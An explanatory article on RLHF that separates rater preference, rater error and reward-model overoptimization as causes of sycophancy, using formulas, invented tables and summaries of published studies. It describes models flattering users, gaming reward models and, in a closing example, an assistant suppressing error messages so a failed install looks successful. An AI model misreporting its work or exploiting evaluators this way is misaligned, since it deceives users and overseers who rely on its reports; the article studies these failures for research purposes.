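# How to tell whether failures of feedback-trained language models come from rater preferences, rater errors or reward-model overoptimization

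## How feedback training works and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which response they will choose. Training then shifts the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly. The method is appealing because judging an answer is usually easier than writing a good one, and far easier than writing a formula for what makes an answer good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the primary strategy for finetuning large language models before deployment.

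Language models trained on feedback often flatter users, claim more than they know, and defend wrong answers with plausible arguments. Some of this behavior is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. These faults could arise at several points. The raters (the people, or sometimes models, whose judgments produce the training feedback) may like such answers or overlook their errors. The reward model, which learns to predict the raters' judgments, may predict them badly, and the language model may be trained so hard to score well that it exploits those mistakes. The behavior may also predate the feedback training. The same bad answer can fit any of these explanations, so telling them apart requires looking carefully at what happens at each stage.

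### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but doesn't consistently answer questions truthfully. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to have information about the misconception, but they don't want it to assert the misconception half the time.

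*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of what comes next. It describes how the researchers built OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote example responses and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

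Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, with 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. The researchers used these comparisons, known as preference data, to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They built it by removing the last layer of a fine-tuned language model and training the rest to output a score.

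In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Most of the responses that contractors compared in that project came from the supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, so the reward model often had to score kinds of text that contractors had seldom judged. Two contractors made the same choice only 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy, or 69.6% for contractors whose choices it had not trained on. The researchers put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because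 they cared more about those. A contractor who followed the training priorities perfectly could therefore still pull the model away from the evaluation standard.

### Turning choices into scores

To get from "this one is better" to a number, most pipelines use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues use it in a form equivalent to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}$$

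Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, written $y_1 \succ y_2$. In this model, raters' choices depend on a hidden score, $r^*$. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $e^t$ can also be written $\exp(t)$. Dividing through gives $\sigma(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, $y_1$ has a 50% chance of being chosen. If its score is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is five points higher, the chance is more than 99%.

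Nobody observes $r^*$. Developers therefore train a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights, by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

in which $y_w$ is the response that the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater passed over, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the preference data. The loss is small when the reward model gives chosen responses a clear lead.

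Under this formula, only differences between the reward scores of responses to the same prompt matter, because adding the same amount to all of them changes no predicted choice. More importantly, the formula has no term for truth. The hidden score is whatever best accounts for the raters' choices. If raters reliably pick a confident falsehood over a hesitant correct answer, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the falsehood higher.

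### Optimizing against the scores

The reinforcement learning stage tries to raise the reward model's score without letting the policy wander too far from where it started. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

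The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. The first term is the average score that the policy earns when it draws a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting point, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the starting one. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the policy comes to favor responses that the reference policy rarely wrote. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that movement, so a small $\beta$ means hard optimization. (Some papers use the same letter for the inverse, which reverses the reading.)

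The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it has seen. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often produce nonsense that scores well. Instead of a penalty, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a fixed limit, maximizing the score subject to a KL divergence of at most $K$. They argue that the right limit depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, since scores fitted to little data become unreliable with less optimization.

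The penalized objective has an exact solution, and it makes the effect of optimization easy to see:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The best policy is the old policy with every response reweighted by its score. If one response scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 55 when $\beta$ is a quarter. Real training only approximates this solution.

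Developers can apply the same optimization pressure in other ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the equation above so that developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that pushing such methods too far still causes the same kind of deterioration, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true standard.

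Current pipelines are also more complicated than the textbook version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a GPT-4o update that the company rolled back, describes supervised fine-tuning on responses "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published behavior guidelines, and whether users like them. Some of the signals may not involve a rater. For example, a program that runs unit tests on code can supply a reward directly. The developer also has to decide how to weight the signals, and can get this wrong even if each signal is sound on its own.

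### Four scores for one response

For a single learned signal, it helps to imagine four different scores for the same response.

The true reward is the score a response deserves by the developer's intended standard, such as correctness. The informed judgment is the score a rater would give if they knew the response's errors and had enough time, tools and expertise. The actual verdict is the score a rater gives under working conditions. The reward-model score is the number that training uses. Raters differ, so the informed judgment and the actual verdict are best treated as averages over the pool of raters.

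The nearest published precedent, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes an oracle reward, a human reward from raters short of time, and a training reward that imitates the human one. The oracle reward usually comes from experts working without a time limit, so it doesn't separate the true reward from informed judgment. This may do little harm when a question has a checkable answer, but it hides cases in which people know an answer is flattering nonsense and still prefer it.

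With four scores, the distance between what training rewards and what the developer wants splits into three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reward-model score} - \text{true reward} ={}& (\text{informed judgment} - \text{true reward}) \\
&+ (\text{actual verdict} - \text{informed judgment}) \\
&+ (\text{reward-model score} - \text{actual verdict})
\end{aligned}$$

The middle scores cancel, so the equation holds for any numbers. The three brackets are, in order, rater preference, rater error and reward-model error. Any of them can be negative, so two can offset each other, and a small total gap doesn't prove that the parts are small.

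A rater preference is any departure from the intended standard that would persist even if the rater had full information. Examples include a fondness for praise and the change of priorities in the InstructGPT project, although the raters there were only following the developers' wishes.

Rater errors are judgments that raters would change if they had full information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a typical case among the common defects of preference data, in which a rater prefers a wrong answer because it is fluent. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with raters who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle it looked like a grasp. More time would not have helped those raters, who lacked a view from the side. This is why the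 definition of informed judgment requires more than ample time.

A reward model can be wrong even when every label is right, because many different scoring rules fit the same finite set of choices. If longer answers were better throughout the preference data, for example, the reward model may learn to favor length and give high scores to answers that are merely padded. In a toy experiment in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), the reward model stayed well short of the optimum even though a single consistent annotator had supplied all the labels. The paper also reports that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, but this figure isn't a measure of rater error, because annotators and experts may differ in taste as well as in knowledge.

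### A worked example

Suppose a student asks whether a proof is correct, and it isn't. Response A politely points out the flaw. Response B praises the proof and fills the gap with a step that looks valid but is wrong. The scores below are invented and use Bradley-Terry units.

| | True reward | Informed judgment | Actual verdict | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
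| B: flattering, subtly wrong | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

B deserves a 3. A rater who knows that the patch fails still gives it a 5 because the praise is pleasant, which adds 2 points of rater preference. A rater in a hurry misses the bad step and gives it a 7, which adds 2 points of rater error. The reward model was trained on many comparisons that warm, confident responses won, so it gives too much weight to B's warmth and scores B at 9. This adds 2 points of reward-model error, for a total gap of 6.

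B beats A only in the last column. By the Bradley-Terry formula, informed raters would choose B about 5% of the time and hurried raters about 27%, while the reward model predicts 73%. Removing any one of the three sources would leave B at 7, behind A, so all three count as causes, not just the reward model, under the test "would B have won without it?"

### Overoptimization as a search

Overoptimization is further optimization that raises the reward model's score while the true reward falls. Further optimization changes how often the policy produces B but none of B's four scores, so overoptimization is not a fourth term in the sum.

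A third response makes this visible. Let C be a vague, unhelpful answer that scores 4 on all four scales, and let the policy start out writing C half the time, A 49% of the time and B 1% of the time. Applying the exact solution from above, with a steadily lower price on movement, gives these averages:

| Optimization | Share of B | Average reward-model score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
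| None | 1% | 6.01 | 5.95 |
| β = 2 | 3% | 7.56 | 7.39 |
| β = 1 | 5% | 7.98 | 7.67 |
| β = 0.5 | 13% | 8.13 | 7.34 |
| β = 0.25 | 53% | 8.53 | 5.36 |

Light optimization replaces C with A, as the developer hoped. Once C is nearly gone, the model can raise its score further only by writing more of B. The reward-model score then keeps rising while the true reward falls below its starting value.

How a reward model's errors are distributed matters as well as how large they are. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the simplest case, in which the score is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the total variance. If noise makes up half the variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true reward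 on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. For it to fall, the errors must depart from this pattern, for instance by being concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues suspect that this happens mainly because optimization leads the policy to produce text unlike anything the reward model trained on.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a large reward model in place of human raters, and its experiments cover only the mismatch between the trained reward model and the labels. The paper explicitly excludes a second mismatch, between the labels and what people actually want. The two are easy to confuse because both are called overoptimization. Even if a reward model reproduced its raters' judgments perfectly, optimizing against it could still produce responses that raters wrongly like or wrongly believe.

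Optimization can only select from responses the starting policy can already produce, and those depend on earlier training. If the starting policy in the example wrote A and C half the time each and never wrote B, the strongest optimization setting in the table would bring the true reward to almost exactly 8, with the same reward model and the same raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result for the idealized solution and concludes that optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases". The change in how often a policy agrees with a user's false belief scales with the share of its starting responses that agree, multiplied by the share that don't. If the starting policy almost always or almost never agrees, that product is close to zero and optimization has little effect on the rate.

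In practice "never" is too strong, since a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly any text. The reward can act on B only if B appears often enough in training. Earlier training can also affect the reward model. Casper and colleagues point out that if the base model's confident answers tend to be correct, a reward model will learn to reward confidence, and the policy will then give confident answers whether or not they are right.

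Identifying the cause of a failure matters because different causes need different remedies. Giving raters better information can reduce their errors without changing their preferences, and a better reward model or lighter optimization does not remove a habit the policy already had. The cause also affects how the problem is likely to change, since rater error should grow as answers become harder to check, but the other causes need not.

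## Comparing raters' quick choices with informed judgments

Preference data are the obvious place to start looking for the cause of sycophancy, because they should show whether raters tend to choose agreeable answers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from the features:

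$$P(R_A \succ R_B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly raters favor responses with more of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that the score comes from a short list of named features instead of a neural network.

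The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons held out from the fitting, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. With all other features equal, an advantage on any one feature moved a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped a response. When Sharma and colleagues refitted the formula on six subsets of the data, and again with individual features left out, agreement remained near the top, although assertiveness sometimes ranked above it.

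Raters in this dataset therefore rewarded both agreement and truth, which pull in opposite directions whenever a user is wrong. (When the same researchers used best-of-n sampling with a reward model trained partly on these data, some kinds of sycophancy rose and others fell.)

The regression can't show why raters choose responses that agree with the user. Take a pair in which response A endorses a user's false belief and response B corrects it. In one pool of raters, everybody knows that A is wrong, but 30% choose it anyway because they think agreeing is kinder. In another pool, nobody would knowingly choose A, but 60% can't tell which response is right and pick at random. Raters choose A 30% of the time in both pools, so the data are identical. More comparisons would only make the 30% estimate more precise. GPT-4's truthfulness labels don't help either, because they record whether GPT-4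 judged a response true, not whether the rater knew it was.

Raters may also have preferred some responses that agreed with the user because those responses were correct. Users are often right, and if GPT-4 failed to recognize some correct responses as truthful, the formula could attribute to agreement some of the effect of truthfulness.

Evidence that raters neglect facts is ambiguous in the same way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in model outputs and a different group score the outputs for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may not have cared much about facts, or they may have missed the errors, since finding a factual error takes work and a refusal is obvious at a glance.

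### Judging the same responses twice

Researchers can separate these explanations by having two groups of raters judge the same pairs of responses. The first group works under ordinary conditions, while the second has more time, better tools, relevant expertise, or a written critique that points out the flaws. If the second group rejects the bad responses that the first group chose, the first group was making errors, but if it chooses them too, the raters apparently like them.

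Let $p_{\text{quick}}$ be the share of ordinary raters who choose the worse response, $p_{\text{informed}}$ the share of informed raters who do, and $p_{\text{standard}}$ the share who would if they judged purely by the developer's standard. Then

$$p_{\text{quick}} - p_{\text{standard}} = (p_{\text{quick}} - p_{\text{informed}}) + (p_{\text{informed}} - p_{\text{standard}})$$

The first bracket on the right reflects rater error and the second reflects rater preference.

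In the earlier example of the flawed proof, hurried raters chose the flattering response about 27% of the time and informed raters about 5%. By the same formula, raters whose scores matched the true reward would have chosen it 0.7% of the time. Error therefore accounts for 22 percentage points and preference for only 4, even though each added 2 points to the flattering response's score. The logistic curve flattens near its ends, so the same change in score changes the percentage less there. Converting the percentages back into scores first makes it possible to tell which cause is larger.

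Researchers should draw both groups from the same pool of people and randomly assign who gets the extra information. Verdicts vary even without new information, as the InstructGPT contractors' did, so the experiment also needs a group that judges the same responses again without it. It also helps to count how many verdicts change in each direction, since the average can stay the same while raters correct some mistakes and make new ones.

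### Raters who could not check the answer

Sharma and colleagues ran a separate study that comes close to the uninformed half of this design. They assembled 266 misconceptions, about half of them from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast about health myths. GPT-4 generated the others, and one of the researchers checked them using web searches. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One response explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued convincingly that the user was right.

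To make the false responses persuasive, the researchers instructed a model to deceive its readers subtly, sampled 4,096 responses for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in all. They saw the prompt and both responses and had to pick the better one without looking anything up.

The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful response, but they did so less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, gave a higher probability of being true.

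This pattern looks more like rater error than rater preference. The raters did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so they had little reason to feel flattered by agreement or insulted by a correction. They also couldn't check the claims, and the false responses were meant to fool them. If raters liked responses that side with the user, they should have liked them about as much on easy misconceptions as on hard ones.

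The study's results have other possible explanations. Each false response had been selected from 4,096 candidates and the truthful ones had not, so some raters may have preferred the false responses because they were better written. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. The hardest group includes debatable statements, such as the claim that human diets are worse now because of processed and junk food, and a rater who sided with the user on one of these may not have made a mistake. The main limitation is that no second group of raters judged the same pairs with internet access, which would have made the study a direct test.

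Hosking and colleagues compared ordinary judgments with more careful ones. They told several models to write cautiously, to write authoritatively, or to vary how complex their language was, and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the outputs. The three researchers annotated a subset carefully themselves, to estimate the true error rates. The shares of outputs that each group marked as containing a factual error were:

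| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. For the cautious outputs, the crowdworkers' error rate was more than half the researchers' rate, but for the authoritative ones it was less than a tenth. (The cautious outputs may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.)

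The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they received 60 pence for each pair and earned a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, including questions about six other kinds of error. They may therefore have had too little time to search for the facts they needed to make an informed judgment.

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the researchers annotated only 300 examples for each kind of error, or about 60 for each of the five writing instructions, and were testing their own hypothesis. Still, whether an output contained errors was a factual question. A liking for confident prose could not change the right answer, although it may well have made the crowdworkers less suspicious.

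### Giving raters better information

Experiments with written critiques test informed judgments more directly. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of a passage. They then asked people to list as many flaws in each summary as they could and to rate its quality from 1 to 7. For each summary, one person worked unaided and another from the same pool saw eight critiques written by a model.

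People who rated model-written summaries without help found at least one flaw in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6. When people had critiques of the same summaries, they found flaws in 78% of cases and the average rating fell to 4.9, so the difference came from the critiques. Neither condition had a time limit, and people with critiques took only slightly longer, which suggests that lack of time was not the main problem.

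A lower rating is not necessarily more accurate, since a stream of complaints could persuade people to dislike a good summary. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers also judged whether the flaws people reported were real, and accepted 73% of those found without critiques and 71% of those found with them. The critiques therefore helped people find more real flaws without noticeably raising the share of false alarms.

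Even so, people with critiques missed more than half of the planted flaws. If people still like a misleading summary after reading a critique, they may actually prefer it, or they may have missed the flaw again. The number of choices that raters stick with after getting more information is therefore an upper limit on how many reflect preference, provided that the information is sound and doesn't push raters toward worse choices.

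McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, took the same approach to real training data. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find problems in other models' answers, then ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training responses that one contractor had called flawless. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the response alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless responses.

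The 6% shows how often a new reviewer would have changed the verdict without a critique. It is an imperfect baseline because the 24% covers only responses that the critic had singled out, which were probably worse than average to begin with. Some of the 18-point difference therefore reflects the critic's skill at choosing which responses to question, not its effect on the reviewer. This matters a good deal for estimating how much critiques improve a given judgment, but hardly at all for finding rater error, because the first contractor had called all of these responses flawless.

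Even with about an hour and the right tools, raters reviewing code can fall well short of an informed judgment. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT to review code containing planted bugs. The contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on a typical review and could run the code and consult manuals. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the bugs than they did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular software libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

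In both of these projects, someone had to know where the flaws were to tell whether the help had worked. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, built an experimental design around this need. Following a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, they call it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts, who only grade those results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice, and clinicians then assess the advice.

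Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so that an answer key could replace the experts. Some questions came from academic and professional exams. Others were about short stories of around 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. They could talk to a language model that provided a lot of information but often made mistakes. With its help, their accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than the model's alone and up to 36 points higher than their own without help.

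The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant per task from the results for doing too well without help. On the exam questions, that participant scored 84% unaided, while the other four averaged 57%. The exclusion was reasonable because sandwiching requires people who lack some of the necessary knowledge, but the gap shows that raters recruited in the same way can differ greatly in how many errors they make.

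Sandwiching is a good way to measure rater error and to check whether a source of help informs people. But researchers can learn almost nothing about rater preference from the version Bowman and colleagues ran, because participants had to find the correct answer regardless of which answer they liked more. To measure preference too, researchers would have to ask participants which response they would choose for themselves once they knew the correct answer.

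### Evidence that people like the answers

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides evidence for preference from two preregistered experiments in which 1,604 participants received personal advice from models. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. The researchers also tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when a user described manipulating or deceiving somebody.

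The raters in these experiments were the people being flattered, unlike the crowdworkers in the study of misconceptions, so the experiments are much better suited to detecting a preference for agreement. They are also relevant to training pipelines like OpenAI's, which reward responses that users like. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was off, although users in trials seemed to like it.

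However, these ratings don't establish that the users wanted flattery and knew they were getting it. Someone told that they handled a quarrel well may rate the answer highly because praise is pleasant or because they now believe it. If they rate it highly mainly because they believe it, their rating contains an error, and they might revise it after hearing the other person's side. A better test would give some participants a fair account of that side, or tell them that the model had been set up to agree, and then ask them to rate the answers again.

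Comparing equally correct responses is another way to isolate preference, because raters have no factual error to overlook. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that, even when responses are equally correct, raters tend to favor those to which a base model assigns higher probability. This tendency is called typicality bias because likely text is conventional and familiar.

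Because the tendency follows the model's own probabilities, optimization can magnify it. Suppose that raters add a bonus of $a \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to whatever else they value in a response, which can be written $r_0(x,y)$. For simplicity, suppose also that the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ finds the same text likely as the base model does. Putting this score into the exact solution for the optimized policy gives

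$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + a/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_0(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two responses are equally good but one is ten times as likely under the starting policy, raters with $a$ = 0.25 choose the more familiar one 64% of the time. With $\beta$ also at 0.25, the exponent on the starting probability is 2, so the optimized policy produces the familiar response a hundred times as often as the other. A mild preference for familiar responses can therefore make a model repetitive.

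Controlling for correctness rules out only one kind of error. Familiar text is easy to read, and raters may mistake this ease for insight or careful thought. If so, they might change their minds after a closer look. Part of their preference for familiar text may also be legitimate, if the developer wants answers that are easy to read.

Repetitive writing doesn't prove that raters caused it, either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Fixing the repetition doesn't identify its cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, which prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities and then draws one at random. This can restore variety without changing the raters,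 the reward model or the weights, so it could work whichever of them caused the repetition.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

Critiques can mislead raters as well as inform them. McAleese and colleagues found that their critic models reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did. People working with a critic made fewer such mistakes than the critic alone, but more than people without one. This is hard to avoid because critiques that make more claims identify more real bugs but also more false ones. If a critic reports a nonexistent flaw in the honest response, raters may judge that response worse, and their changed verdicts will look like corrected errors.

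Planted flaws help with this, as they did for Saunders and colleagues, because the experimenters know what a correct critique should contain. It would also help to give raters critiques of both responses in a pair and to include some pairs in which neither response has a serious flaw. If raters mark down good responses as readily as bad ones, the critiques are making them harsher but not better informed. Saunders and colleagues first had people compare responses but found this harder to work with than asking for flaws, so their findings concern ratings of single summaries, not choices between two responses.

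If the informed group consists of experts, their choices may differ from ordinary raters' because of taste as well as knowledge. An expert programmer may notice a bug that a contractor missed, but may also prefer terse answers, dislike praise, or care about elegance that most users wouldn't notice. Experts are therefore more useful for finding errors than for making the final choice. Ordinary raters can be told what the experts found and asked to choose again, so that any change reflects what those raters learned.

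The hardest problem is that informing people may change what they want. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from people who had just checked the outputs for errors and from people who had not. For almost every kind of error, the scores tracked errors more closely among those who had checked. They may have noticed more errors. But spending several minutes looking for mistakes may also make people care about mistakes more than they normally would, in which case the exercise changed the preference it was meant to reveal. No system's average score differed by more than 0.13 on a five-point scale between the two groups, and the change was mostly in which outputs people marked down.

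Asking uninformed raters which response is more accurate and which they prefer can reveal a preference without a critique, if they pick the flattering response while calling it less accurate. But people find it hard to keep the two questions apart. Hosking and colleagues tested raters' attention by including some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also rated them as less factual, even though the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. A rater who enjoys a flattering response may likewise report that it is accurate. Asking raters to explain their choices is not much more reliable, since people sometimes justify a choice they never made, an effect known as choice blindness.

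Suppose a user likes a flattering response until someone points out the flattery, then rejects it out of embarrassment. The naive-versus-informed comparison counts the initial preference as an error because it disappeared once the user knew more. But the user may have sincerely enjoyed the praise, and may enjoy it again the next day. The comparison can't establish which reaction is the user's real preference, even if it measures both accurately, so a developer who wants to train on informed judgments has to choose between them.

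## Whether training teaches models to exploit rater errors

Studies comparing quick judgments with informed ones show that raters miss many flaws, but those studies kept the responses fixed and changed what the raters knew. Training changes the responses and can make flaws that raters regularly overlook more common. A policy could therefore become harder to evaluate without getting better at its task.

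### Rewarding the appearance of success

Raters often see only part of what a model did. For example, they may not see the web pages it read or the commands it ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what feedback training does in this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed a rater who wants exactly what the developer wants but has to guess what happened from an incomplete record.

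In their model, $s$ is everything that happened, $G(s)$ is its true value, and $O(s)$ is the part the rater sees. After seeing that part, the rater assigns a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ to each course of events $s'$ that might have produced it. The value the rater sees in $s$ is the average over those guesses:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

The rater then chooses between records by the Bradley-Terry formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the hidden score. Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary reward modeling recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Because the reward model adds no error and the rater wants nothing the developer dislikes, the whole gap between the training reward and the true reward comes from rater error.

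Their main example is an assistant that tries to install CUDA, a software package for Nvidia graphics chips, while the rater sees only the log. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors are suppressed. A failed one normally leaves an error message, but with errors suppressed, the log looks as if the assistant never tried.

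In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 5, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know it failed. The installation works half the time. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the installation, and so values that log at −1.5.

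| Assistant's behavior | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.5 |
| Install normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 1.75 |

Training against this rater favors hiding errors, which is the worst of the three options. But if the rater thought a hidden failure was more than two-thirds likely, an empty log would look worse to them than an error message, and training would favor installing normally. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of their own version of the example, the assistant's behavior switched exactly where their theory predicted.

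In a failure called deceptive inflation, the policy makes the rater overestimate its work more than the optimal policy would, and so looks better than that policy. The word "deceptive" describes the effect on the rater's beliefs and doesn't imply that the model intends it.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification: the policy gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. In their second example, a rater who tends to assume an installation was skipped when the log shows nothing pushes the assistant toward long, detailed logs that the rater would rather not read.

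A short argument shows that these two failures cover every case in which training settles on the wrong policy. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value to the rater, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

If the policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$, it must also have a higher $E^+ - E^-$. This means that its $E^+$ is higher (deceptive inflation), its $E^-$ is lower (overjustification), or both.

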